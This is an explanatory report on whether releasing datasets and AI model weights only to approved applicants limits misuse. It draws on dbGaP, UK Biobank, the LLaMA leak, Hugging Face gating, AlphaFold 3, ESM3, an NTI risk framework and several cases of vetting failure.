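# Whether Releasing Model Weights Only to Approved Applicants Limits Misuse

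## How release on application works, for data and for model weights

Gated release means giving downloadable copies of data or an AI model only to approved applicants. Biomedical repositories have worked this way for about two decades. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has given approved researchers copies of genetic and health records from its repository dbGaP since 2007. UK Biobank, a charity that holds health records, measurements and genetic data on 500,000 volunteers, opened to researchers in March 2012. Some AI developers also release models this way, as Meta did with its LLaMA language model in 2023. They hope to give researchers access while keeping the model from people who would misuse it.

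Release on application has a long and fairly well documented record for data, but a short one for model weights. The two processes share most of their parts: a form, a check on the applicant, a contract and a file.

### What weights are and what a holder can do with them

A trained AI model consists of code and a long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training adjusts these numbers using many examples, and they determine what the model produces from any input. Anyone who has the weights and the code can run the model without the developer's involvement.

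A 2024 report on openly available weights by NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, describes what people can do once they have a model's weights. They can change the model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a modest set of new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training from scratch. It can teach a model a neglected language, and it can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. People with the weights can also run the model on private or rented machines, where the developer can't see how it is used. They can pass the file to others, and the developer has no way to recall it. The report is about public release, but an approved applicant who has the file can do all of these things too. The approval requirement affects how many people, and which people, can do them.

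Someone who has a model's weights still needs the hardware to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimates the hardware needed for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 810 gigabytes of memory, so it needs at least eleven of Nvidia's H100 processors, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Rounding every weight to a single byte lowers the minimum to eight. The processors alone cost at least $200,000 for the rounded version and $300,000 for the full one. This expense informally limits who can run the largest models, but people can rent such machines by the hour, and small models run on a personal computer. Expense also does very little to stop copying, since 810 gigabytes fits on one ordinary hard drive.

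### Between open download and hosted access

Open download lets anyone take a copy of the file. A provider that offers hosted access keeps the file and lets people use the model on its own system, through a web page or a programming interface. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a host can monitor what users do, limit how much they use the model, and block any of them at any time.

In a gated release, the provider chooses the recipients and knows their names, as with hosted access. Once they have the weights, the provider cannot see how they use them, as with an open download, and its only remaining control is a contract. NTIA mentions giving weights only to vetted researchers as one form of "structured access", and notes separately that licence terms restricting use can be hard to enforce.

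Holders of sensitive data face the same choice. Their equivalent of hosted access is a secure environment, where researchers analyse the records on the custodian's system and are not meant to take them out. UK Biobank moved most of its users to such a platform in 2024, after twelve years of letting researchers download data.

### One application from form to expiry

A cardiologist at an American university who wants the individual records from a heart study in dbGaP must first be senior enough to apply. NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* limits applications to permanent employees at roughly the level of a professor or senior researcher. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows may work with the data under such a person's oversight. UK Biobank, by contrast, lets a student lead an application, at a reduced fee, if the supervisor is also on it.

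The dbGaP application form is short. According to the *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009), a help file from NCBI, the NIH centre that runs dbGaP, an applicant selects datasets, lists colleagues, names an IT director responsible for computer security, and describes the research in at most 2,000 characters, or about 300 words. A collaborator at another university must file a separate request. Applicants to UK Biobank can write a lay summary of up to 4,000 characters. They also answer questions about conflicts of interest and whether the output might be contentious, and confirm that the research concerns health and serves the public interest.

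To check identity and affiliation, dbGaP relies on the employer. The request goes automatically to the university's signing official, who has authority to bind the institution legally and who reviews and co-signs it. NIH takes that official's details from its own grants system and does not accept a personal email address. UK Biobank checks the individual more directly. Under its *Access Procedures* (2022), staff review each researcher's CV, list of peer-reviewed papers and department website to determine whether the person is real, properly employed and a bona fide researcher. The institution must have a track record in health research and operate from a country free of UK, US and EU sanctions. According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), staff run both institutions and individuals through sanctions-checking software.

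Each dbGaP dataset has a data access committee, which next reviews the purpose of the research and decides whether to approve the application. The committee mainly checks whether the cardiologist's project falls within the uses that people in the heart study consented to, which might be limited to research on heart disease. It may also ask questions if the intent is unclear or the results could stigmatise a group. In 2017 a review took two weeks on average. The most common reasons for rejection, according to NIH, are mundane: an inadequate ethics approval letter, a research statement that does not match the consent, and personnel errors such as applicants naming themselves as their own signing official.

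UK Biobank's reviewers check whether the project meets the access criteria and is feasible. They do not see it as their job to "second guess the science" unless an application looks untenable, absurd or unethical, and they send unusual or contentious cases to a committee of the board. Reviewers at both UK Biobank and NIH judge what the applicant has written, not whether the applicant means it. For that, NIH relies on the university, which certifies that the research statement is truthful.

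The use agreement is the contract that limits purpose, sharing and retention. The version NIH has used since 25 January 2025 binds the cardiologist, the university and NIH itself. Approved users, the people NIH has cleared to receive the data, may work only on the project they described. They may not try to identify or contact anyone in the dataset, or give or sell the data to anyone outside the approved request. If data get out, users must tell NIH within 24 hours and then send a detailed written report within three business days. NIH can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* condenses the terms into seven promises and names loss of access as the penalty for breaking one. UK Biobank's equivalent is a Material Transfer Agreement, which it refuses to negotiate. The lead researcher and a second person with authority to bind the institution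 must both sign it, and the applicant must pay the fee before UK Biobank releases any data.

To get data from dbGaP, the cardiologist logs in to the account used for the application, assembles encrypted packages, downloads them and decrypts them with the project's key. The university then keeps the records on its own servers or with a cloud company it has chosen. At UK Biobank, release takes an average of 15 weeks from application, and now mostly means getting an account on the hosted platform.

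Approval at dbGaP lasts one year. Before it expires, the cardiologist must renew or close the project and, either way, report on publications, progress and any violations of the terms. Closing the project requires destroying every copy, including those in the cloud, although the university may keep, in encrypted form, the minimum data needed to support published results. NIH posts the investigator's name, institution and research statement on a public website. UK Biobank allows projects 36 months. Each institution files an annual report attesting that it has kept to the agreement, and UK Biobank's staff check that the resulting papers fall within the approved scope and that their authors are registered researchers. This is a narrow outside check, and nearly everything else a custodian learns about a downloaded copy comes from the people who hold it.

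UK Biobank is changing its procedure. It closed its platform in April 2026 after a breach of its terms. Under *UKB-RAP* (Collins, 2026), a notice from the charity's chief executive, only researchers and institutions whose training, annual reports and data deletion are in order can regain access. In mid-November UK Biobank was still waiting for the British government's approval to let existing users back in, according to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet Caixin. UK Biobank hopes to take new applications again in late 2026.

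A developer that gates its weights can follow all of these steps, replacing the use agreement with a licence and providing a download link at the end. It can also skip most of them, since no rule requires it to ask for an institution's co-signature or an annual report, or to set an expiry date. The release is still technically gated even if the developer approves everyone who fills in the form.

### The Five Safes as a checklist

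The Five Safes is a standard framework for analysing how access to data is managed. The UK Office for National Statistics devised it in 2003 to describe its own secure research facility, and a fifth part, safe data, was added in 2007. In *The ‘Five Safes’*, Felix Ritchie states each part as a question. The table lists these questions with UK Biobank's answers for its own system and the nearest equivalent for weights that an approved applicant has downloaded.

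| Part | Question | UK Biobank's answer | Nearest equivalent for downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this use appropriate? | Approved health research in the public interest | The purpose stated on the form |
| Safe people | Can the users be trusted? | Staff vet all researchers | Whatever check the developer makes |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit unauthorised use? | A contract with strict security requirements | Licence terms only |
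| Safe data | Could the data themselves reveal someone? | Records without names or other direct identifiers | Built-in safeguards, which a holder can remove |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal someone? | Staff review publications | None |

Ritchie recommends first judging each part alone, assuming the others can be arranged, and then judging all five together. Safety on each part is a matter of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. An operator may leave out a control, as anyone who posts data on the open internet does, but should admit that it is missing rather than pretend it is irrelevant. The framework does not specify how much safety is enough.

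UK Biobank's answers on settings and outputs are weaker than their labels suggest. For settings, it relies on a contract, which is only a promise about a facility that someone else runs. For outputs, it reviews publications, which include only the results that researchers choose to publish and not everything they take away. An output check would cover more, because staff or software would inspect files before they left a secure environment. A custodian can do that only if the work happens on its own system. UK Biobank points out, though, that the software behind today's secure environments did not exist in 2012.

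Even fewer controls apply to model weights. After download, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on what the gatekeeper learned about the applicant and the project before approving the request. De-identification carries over to every copy of a dataset, and a model's safeguards carry over too, but the holder can train them away.

British policy on genetic data has moved further towards the Five Safes framework. Government guidance from July 2026 bases its protective security measures on the framework, according to the Health Research Authority's statement *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026).

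### How a gate can fail

A bad-faith approval happens when an applicant gets access by hiding who they are or what they intend. Whoever approved the application made a mistake that better vetting would, in principle, have caught.

A leak happens when an approved user's copy reaches someone who wasn't approved, on purpose or by accident. The user may have sold the file, lent a colleague a password, or uploaded a folder without checking its contents. Vetting does much less to prevent leaks, because an application form doesn't show whether a researcher is careful.

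A user who applied honestly can also misuse what they receive. They keep the copy to themselves but later do something the agreement forbids, such as running a different study or trying to work out whose record is whose (re-identification). Reviewing the application could not have revealed this, because the user had not yet planned it.

UK Biobank's 2026 committee report sorts its risks in a similar way, into access that should never have been granted, use outside the terms, and carelessness. The categories overlap somewhat. The report lists selling the data under unlawful use, for instance, though a sale is also a leak. Separating them is still useful because they have different remedies and the risks grow differently. A bad-faith approval gives the material to one more person or group. A leak can make it available to everyone, and the chance of a leak grows with the number of honest holders,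 even if the gatekeeper rejects every bad-faith applicant. If each of *n* holders independently has a probability *p* of letting a copy out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a thousand, a purely illustrative figure, that chance is about 10 per cent for 100 holders and 63 per cent for 1,000.

### What it means to limit misuse

"Limits misuse" can mean three different things, and a gate may manage one of them without the others.

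Prevention is the strongest way that release on application can limit misuse. Someone who would have misused the data or weights never gets a usable copy, or is put off by the application form and gives up. People usually have this effect in mind, but it is hard to measure because someone who never applied leaves no record.

Delay is a weaker protection, because the would-be misuser still gets the material, only later than an open download would have allowed. Its value depends on what happens in the meantime. NTIA describes staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually so that safety researchers can work and risks can emerge before wider release. It also argues for judging any release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what other models and technologies already make possible. By that standard, restricting access to a model delays misuse only until someone publishes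 an equally capable one.

The third meaning is traceability. The misuse happens, but the gatekeeper can find out whose copy was used and act against that user, and the prospect of being caught may deter others. UK Biobank gives participants different identifying codes in each dataset it releases, so that researchers cannot link their datasets. These codes should also help it identify which project a leaked file came from. Copies of a model's weights are identical unless the developer marks each one, so an unmarked copy that leaks does not show which user received it.

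### Whom the gate protects

Releasing data only to approved applicants mainly protects the people in the data. Their consent limits how the data can be used, the ban on re-identifying them protects their privacy, and a breach harms a large but finite group. UK Biobank, for example, can identify and contact its half a million volunteers.

Releasing model weights only to approved applicants mainly protects third parties from what the model can do. These people, such as the targets of fraud or a cyberattack, have no connection with the model, and nobody can list them in advance. There are no study participants whose consent forms a reviewer could check the applicant's stated purpose against. The developer therefore has to decide which purposes are acceptable, and then guess from a few lines on a form whether the applicant's purpose is one of them.

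The division has exceptions. Under its 2025 terms, NIH may also reject a project that could harm US national security, which is a concern about third parties. Weights can also raise the data custodian's problem, because sharing a model that can reproduce its training records also shares those records. UK Biobank's committee sees a reasonable prospect that a model trained on participants' records could reproduce them if given the right prompts.

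## What happened when model weights were released on application

Meta's LLaMA, the best-known gated release of a language model, stayed gated for one week in early 2023. It has dominated the argument about gating weights, but it is a poor guide to how most gated releases work today. Some developers let approved applicants share the weights with anyone. Others care more about commercial use than about misuse, and the information they check ranges from an email address to a named employer.

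### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all 20 tasks Meta tried, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI. People in academia, government, civil society and industry laboratories could apply for a copy, and Meta said it would decide case by case. Approved applicants accepted a non-commercial licence, which Meta said was meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse", in an announcement quoted in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

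On Friday 3 March someone posted a link to the whole set on a public message board. The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also supply it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that LLaMA was now the most powerful language model the public could download.

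Meta did not deny the leak. It told reporters that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still thought its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. How the file got out is unclear from the statement. An approved researcher may have passed on a copy, or someone may have obtained one with a false application. Stricter vetting would have helped mainly against false applications.

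Meta then tried to have copies removed. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, published Meta's copyright complaint, *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), dated 20 March. In it, Meta accused one repository (a project's folder of files) of hosting the model or helping people download it. Programmers had copied that repository many times, and Meta's agent stated that most of the copies infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories.

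Removing a model from the main hosting sites is a significant barrier to many casual misusers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but motivated people can still find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere. In LLaMA's case, honest researchers still had to apply for access while unauthorized copies circulated. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", with a model that was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

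Three months later, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In their letter (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, 2023), they criticised the "seemingly minimal protections" around the release and argued that Meta should have expected the model to spread. They also complained that LLaMA would write a note in which a fraudster poses as someone's son and asks for money, whereas ChatGPT would refuse.

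The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved, by what criteria, and whether it had considered hosted access instead. The number approved matters because a leak becomes more likely as more applicants hold the weights. A leak from 50 carefully chosen laboratories would therefore be much stronger evidence against gating than a leak from several thousand lightly checked applicants.

The senators reported little actual misuse of LLaMA, giving two examples of what people had done with it by June 2023. Some had used it to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder. Researchers at Stanford University had built a chatbot called Alpaca from it, and took the chatbot down after it gave false and troubling answers. Neither is nearly as serious as the fraud and malware that the senators feared, though they said the full extent of abuse remained to be seen. Spam and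 scam messages don't carry the name of the model that wrote them, so a short list of known cases can't establish that little misuse took place. LLaMA is good evidence that weights released only to approved applicants can still spread to others, but it is of little use for judging how much harm follows when they do.

### Releases before LLaMA

In the month before the leak, Solaiman (2023) warned in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that gating is "unreliable as a technical mechanism" for models that people download. Researchers share things within their own circles, and the developer cannot see whether an approved user lends a password or sends the weights to a friend. Solaiman thought gates still had some use because they put some barrier in the way of sharing.

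The weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI, leaked in 2022, 12 days after the company began offering hosted access. Stability AI had planned to release the weights later anyway, so the leak mainly reduced the time it had to find and fix problems. Solaiman contrasts those 12 days with the weeks, months or even years that serious research on a model's social effects usually takes.

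OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, a language model, went more smoothly. In 2019 OpenAI released four versions of increasing size over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. Solaiman mentions no leak of the larger versions during those months. This was a success for staging more than for gating, because OpenAI withheld the larger versions from the public and worked with a few partners rather than many applicants.

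Meta told Vice that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier large language models, which include OPT-175B, from 2022. News outlets don't report on gated models that haven't leaked, so the well-known cases probably make leaks seem more common than they are. But a copy passed quietly from one laboratory to another would also go unreported, which makes leaks seem less common.

### What a gate on Hugging Face checks

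Most gated weights are now on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing downloadable models. It held more than two million models by 2025 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025, *Economies of Open Intelligence*). Any developer there can require users to request access to a model. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, applicants must then agree to share their username and email address. The developer can also add its own questions.

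On Hugging Face, the developer can review each request manually or automatically approve everyone who completes the form. Under either setting, the developer can reject a user later, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. The user then loses access to the download page but keeps any files they have already saved. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so no employer vouches for the applicant as a university's signing official does at dbGaP.

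Automatic approval would not count as controlled access under the minimum standards for repositories of human data that NIH (2025) proposed in a December 2025 draft policy. Repositories would have to review each request before releasing anything, authenticate the requester's identity, restrict sharing with certain countries and follow a recognised security standard. NIH does not regard a repository that only requires users to register as controlled-access. A manual gate on Hugging Face could meet the requirement to review requests if the developer actually read them.

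Some developers use the automatic kind of gate only to record who has accepted their rules. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of Swiss language models, describes a gated download that "records assent to the acceptable-use policy". The weights come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to copy, alter and redistribute them. Such a gate cannot keep the weights from anyone, since the first person to download them may lawfully post a copy elsewhere. A Hugging Face user, kno10, made this point in *Disable "gated access", it is Apache 2* to the developer of a gated model under the same licence, and mentioned having considered posting such a copy.

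Even where the licence is stricter, Hugging Face does not require people who repost a gated model, or publish a fine-tuned version of it, to put the same gate on their copy. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) calls the controls easy to circumvent for this reason and proposes two remedies. The platform could compare new uploads with gated models and apply the original gate to close matches. It could also slightly alter the weights in each download, so that an unauthorised copy could be traced to the person who first received it.

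### How Meta gates its models now

Meta continued to publish the weights of Llama models after the 2023 leak, and its later licences allow much of what the leaker did. The *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT*, which covers a model family released in 2025, lets anyone who clicks "I Accept" copy, modify and distribute the weights, subject to conditions. The access process now serves mainly to get people to accept those conditions.

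The conditions are hard to enforce once the weights have been released. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models by a military, even though the licence explicitly prohibited military use, and concludes that legal terms offer little practical security once weights are public. Meta had chosen to release these models widely, so the allegation weakens the case for relying on a licence but isn't a good test of how well Meta vetted anyone.

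Meta still turns some applicants away. A developer at an American university complained in *Request to download / access Llama 3.3 rejected* that Meta had refused them twice, in emails that referred to a different model, Llama 2. In 2026 a researcher at a Chinese university asked Meta to reconsider refusing access to its image models SAM 3 and SAM 3.1, in a post titled *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*. Neither applicant knew why they had been refused. These are individual complaints and can't show how often Meta refuses people or whether it had good grounds.

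Another applicant who was denied access to Llama 2, posting as Ricardo, asked on Hugging Face's forum how to appeal. A different user wrote that Meta rejects people who live in the European Union, and recommended an ungated copy whose content was "basically the same". The approval process had therefore turned away an applicant who said they had a legitimate use, even though anyone willing to use an unofficial copy could download one without approval.

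### AlphaFold 3

The release of AlphaFold 3 comes closer to the way biomedical repositories handle data. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs developed the model to predict the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other biological molecules. DeepMind offered only hosted access when it described the model in May 2024, and scientists objected that they could not reproduce the results without the code and weights. DeepMind relented and released both on 11 November 2024, as The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) reported. Anyone can download the code, but researchers have to apply for the weights.

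Google DeepMind's application form for the AlphaFold 3 weights is mostly about the applicant's employer. Applicants first give a work email address, a Google account, their name and their country, then the name, country and public website of a non-commercial organisation. DeepMind aims to reply within two or three business days and may refuse anyone at its discretion. Approved users may share the weights within their organisation under the terms, but may not publish them, use them in research for a company or train a similar model on AlphaFold 3's output.

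DeepMind also puts an identifier unique to each application in every file, and it records the request and the download so that it can investigate breaches. If a copy appeared in public with its identifier intact, DeepMind could tell whose it was, which gives approved users a reason to be careful.

The purpose of these restrictions is largely commercial. Isomorphic Labs uses AlphaFold 3 to discover drugs, and DeepMind said at first that hosted access struck the right balance between research and "protecting commercial interests", according to a *Nature* article quoted by Human Progress. *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, notes that DeepMind never explicitly gave biosecurity as a reason. DeepMind had given a similar reason for withholding parts of AlphaMissense, an earlier model that helps researchers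 understand rare genetic diseases, which was to "prevent use in potentially unsafe applications".

No leak of the AlphaFold 3 weights seems to have been reported in the two years since their release. This is the best available example of weights staying with approved applicants, but it is hard to know how much the approval requirement contributed. Far fewer people want a protein model than a chatbot, and those who do can use a hosted version without proving any affiliation, which removes one motive for sharing the weights. Marking the copies may also have helped, but there is no similar release without marks for comparison.

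### ESM3 and its smaller open version

The company EvolutionaryScale offered small, medium and large versions of its protein-design model, ESM3, through hosted access, the largest with 98 billion weights, but let people download only a small one, ESM3-open. EvolutionaryScale describes the small version as "powerful and safe". The claim of safety depends on filtering by the developers, who removed data on viruses from the training set, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins, according to the model's description page, *esm3-sm-open-v1*. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that describes what a protein does.

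EvolutionaryScale handled safety by leaving data out of ESM3-open's training set, a protection that applies to every copy regardless of who downloads it. It used the download requirements to protect its business. Users had to share their contact information with the company and agree to a licence that prohibited commercial use, including drug development.

Biohub, a non-profit research organisation founded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, recruited EvolutionaryScale's team (Rosetta Commons, *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution*, 2026). By May 2026 Biohub's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1* listed the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, but the gate on the same page still showed non-commercial terms for users to accept. Since the gate showed the wrong licence, probably nobody was monitoring it closely.

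On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) made a newer generation of the team's models freely available, including ESMFold2, which predicts protein structures and helps design new proteins. Biohub found that ESMFold2 outperformed AlphaFold 3, and Biohub did not restrict commercial use, according to Scientific American's *New protein-folding AI predicts the structures of 1 billion proteins*. A company that was refused AlphaFold 3's weights because it wanted them for commercial use now has an open alternative.

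### A proposal to match the gate to the risk

The access restrictions described so far rarely depend on how dangerous the model is. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes that they should. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity specialists. It sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and states who should get the full model (code, data and weights) and who should get hosted access. The table lists the levels, with one of the framework's examples for each.

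| Risk level | Example | Who may receive the full model | Who may have hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | All users | All users |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model that nobody has validated in a laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | All users |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
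| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

From level 2 upwards, hosted access is one step easier to get than the full model. Carter and Butchello reason that a host can admit more people because it can monitor use and keep safeguards in place. The checks range from an institutional email address at level 2 to the applicant's project plans at level 4. A tool moves up the scale if it was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism.

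Carter and Butchello also propose limiting onward sharing. At level 2, the licence should allow users to pass the tool only to other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, it should forbid sharing, and they suggest that developers ask for a signature instead of a click.

The weak point is the full-model column at level 4, which would still let anyone with a suitable project download the most dangerous kind of tool. Checking the project doesn't show whether the applicant will keep the file secure, and a single leak would make the tool as available as one at level 1. Carter and Butchello mention that developers could instead let approved users work with the weights inside a protected system that prevents downloading. They leave this optional, but there is a good case for requiring it for level 4 tools.

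The framework is also an untested proposal. Carter and Butchello say that no established method exists for assigning risk levels, and that small academic groups may struggle to keep even simple checks going when staff leave. In one of their case studies, a small international organisation had built a tool that disguises the genetic sequences of toxins and pathogens, to test whether companies that make DNA to order would notice them. It was considering checking each applicant's identity, affiliation and reasons before granting access, and expected to spend staff time on every user as well as money on lawyers. The purpose of these checks is plainly safety, unlike with AlphaFold 3.

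Others have proposed similar restrictions for general-purpose models. *Beyond the Binary* recommends giving downloads only to credentialed researchers when a frontier model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggest that developers might one day restrict some weights to verified users and approved purposes, much as medical databases do, but say this would need careful new design. In comments to NTIA in 2024, Hugging Face suggested that an independent organisation could grant access for specific, well-motivated projects. An independent reviewer would help in cases like AlphaFold 3, where the company that decides on applications has a commercial interest in the outcome.

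### Models trained on patient records

In March 2025, NIH told researchers that a generative AI model trained on its controlled-access genetic data falls under the same use agreement as the data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies such a model, including its weights, as a "data derivative". Approved users may train one if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it when the project closes. A team that wants to keep using its model can apply to renew the project.

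NIH, like UK Biobank, worries that a model may memorise some of its training records and reveal them to anyone who has the model. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025) called the restriction a temporary pause and asked for ways to reduce the risk. The research it listed deals with language models and with privacy techniques in medicine, so it is less certain how readily a model trained on genomes would reveal its records.

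The pause covers every generative model built on these data, even those that have memorised none of the data. So a researcher who trains a model on dbGaP records cannot post it on Hugging Face without NIH's written approval, even if the researcher reviews each request for access.

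## Vetting applicants

People who review requests for data or weights mostly confirm facts about the applicant, such as an employer, a job title or a list of papers. These checks expose crude impostors, but reviewers mainly want to know what the applicant will do with the copy, and a job title is only weak evidence of that.

### Checks at dbGaP, at UK Biobank and in NTI's framework

The table compares the checks at dbGaP and UK Biobank with Carter and Butchello's proposal for people who want to download biological AI tools. The checks that Carter and Butchello suggest are cumulative, so an applicant for a level 4 tool also has to pass those for levels 2 and 3.

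| Check | dbGaP | UK Biobank | NTI framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Left to the employer | CV and department website | Email or phone from level 2; a call or government-issued identification from level 3 |
| Seniority | Permanent post at roughly professor level | None; a student may lead if the supervisor joins | None |
| Institution | Signing official co-signs each request | Track record in health research; second signature on the contract | Affiliation from level 2; support for the project at level 4 |
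| Scientific record | Left to the employer | Peer-reviewed papers | Papers, conferences or a researcher number from level 3 |
| Sanctions and security | NIH may refuse projects that could harm US national security | Software checks people and institutions | None listed |
| Purpose | Must match participants' consent | Health research in the public interest | A reason from level 3; a documented project at level 4 |

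At level 4, Carter and Butchello suggest looking at grant documents or contacting someone else at the institution who knows the applicant's plans. They modelled the checks on those of companies that make DNA to order. These companies often go further for sequences that resemble a pathogen or toxin, requiring signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer.

### What each check can reveal

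An institutional email address shows that the applicant controls an account at the institution. Software can confirm this in seconds, so it is a sensible minimum requirement. But universities give addresses to undergraduates and administrators as well as researchers, and the applicant may be using someone else's account. A video call or passport check confirms who is applying, but it doesn't prevent people from later using an approved colleague's login, as happened in UK Biobank's breach of April 2026.

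Seniority is a rough measure of what an applicant has to lose. Someone with a permanent post could lose it over a serious breach, and few people would spend fifteen years earning one only to get access to a dataset. But seniority isn't evidence about the project, and a seniority rule makes younger researchers depend on someone senior to apply for them.

By co-signing, a signing official confirms that the applicant works at the institution and that the institution accepts the contract. This makes an affiliation much harder to fake, provided the gatekeeper finds the official independently, as NIH does through its grants system. But the official may know nothing about the research beyond what the applicant wrote on the form.

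A long list of real papers is harder to fake than an email address, but checking publications works less well for companies, which may have none. *The consolidated list of unanswered questions for UK Biobank* (2026), by the British campaign group medConfidential, describes an approved company called Flying Troika. The company's website advertised AI services for industries from finance to oil and listed 13 offices, including "Edinburg" and "Maimi". According to medConfidential, it had two employees and a registered office at a house in California. Small companies can do honest research, and UK Biobank may have had information that isn't public, but it is hard to see how this one met the requirement for a track record in health research. Another UK Biobank user was incorporated in Wyoming, where staff could not have looked up the owner in public records, according to medConfidential.

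Sanctions lists are clear, but they cover only names a government has already added, so a check before approval cannot catch an organisation sanctioned a year later. medConfidential, citing reporting by The Guardian, says UK Biobank sent data to an organisation that was already under sanctions, and concludes that UK Biobank was checking only the applicant's country. UK Biobank (2026) now describes a check on every institution and researcher before approval. This would address part of the criticism if staff also repeated the check during the project.

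Governments worry about some applicants who are not on any list. In 2025 intelligence officials expressed concern about UK Biobank because one in five successful applications came from China, according to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*. UK Biobank says it has discussed certain categories of applicants with British security bodies. Advice from these bodies may draw on intelligence that a charity's staff could not gather, but an applicant refused because of it will find the decision hard to contest.

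Applicants can state any purpose they like. On UK Biobank's 2025 form, they answer "Yes" or "Not Sure" when asked to confirm that they intend to do health-related research, and someone planning a forbidden use would answer "Yes". medConfidential says the public version of the form has shrunk from three and a half pages to one, while applications for NHS England's data can run to tens of pages. The review is somewhat more thorough than the form suggests, because applicants also summarise their research and Ethox, an ethics centre at the University of Oxford, reviews applications.

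Checking an applicant's stated purpose catches honest applicants whose projects fall outside the rules, but it is much weaker against applicants who lie. A longer form wouldn't help much, since a dishonest applicant can make up the extra detail too. Detailed answers are more useful once the applicant has the weights, because the gatekeeper can then compare them with what the applicant did.

An approval can be controversial even when nobody lies. *Access to UK Biobank* (2024), an investigation by the British anti-racism group HOPE not hate, criticised UK Biobank for approving Heliospect Genomics in June 2023. The company's chief executive also runs a service that predicts the IQ of embryos created through IVF. UK Biobank replied that it had approved the company for embryo screening in the United States and that this was consistent with its conditions. Such screening is not legal in Britain.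 The disagreement is about which purposes UK Biobank should accept, so checking applicants' identities would not settle it.

### A professor with valid credentials

Bryan Pesta was a tenured full professor at Cleveland State University in Ohio, so he met dbGaP's requirements for employment and seniority. Judge Helene White's federal appeals court opinion, *Bryan Pesta v. Cleveland State Univ* (2025), describes how he used his access. The US court rejected Pesta's claim that the university had fired him for publishing a controversial paper.

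In March 2018 Pesta and a collaborator, John Fuerst, discussed a project on race and IQ scores, and how to get the data for it. They wanted records from a study of about 10,000 adolescents in the Philadelphia area, which NIH held in dbGaP. Over the next six months Pesta sent NIH three requests, each with a different purpose:

- In April he proposed to study whether the sexes differ in general cognitive ability.
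- In July he proposed to study whether genetic ancestry predicts mental health, as an alternative to the view that biased diagnosis explains differences between ethnic groups.
- In September he proposed to compare ways of building polygenic scores, which combine many genetic variants to predict a trait. He wanted to know how well the scores for education and schizophrenia carry over between ethnic groups.

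Eight days before the September request, Pesta sent his university a letter asking for a paid sabbatical to study "why are some people (and groups of people) smarter than others", using estimates of ancestry. The university agreed. White noted that Pesta described the research clearly in that letter, unlike in his requests to NIH. The university, which was answerable to NIH for those requests, therefore already had the real plan in writing, though perhaps in a different office.

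The resulting paper appeared on 30 August 2019. In it, Pesta, Fuerst, Jordan Lasker and Emil Kirkegaard claimed to have found support for the idea that genetics partly explains differences in average intelligence between African Americans and European Americans. The day before, Pesta had renewed his mental health request without mentioning the paper, which a journal had already accepted.

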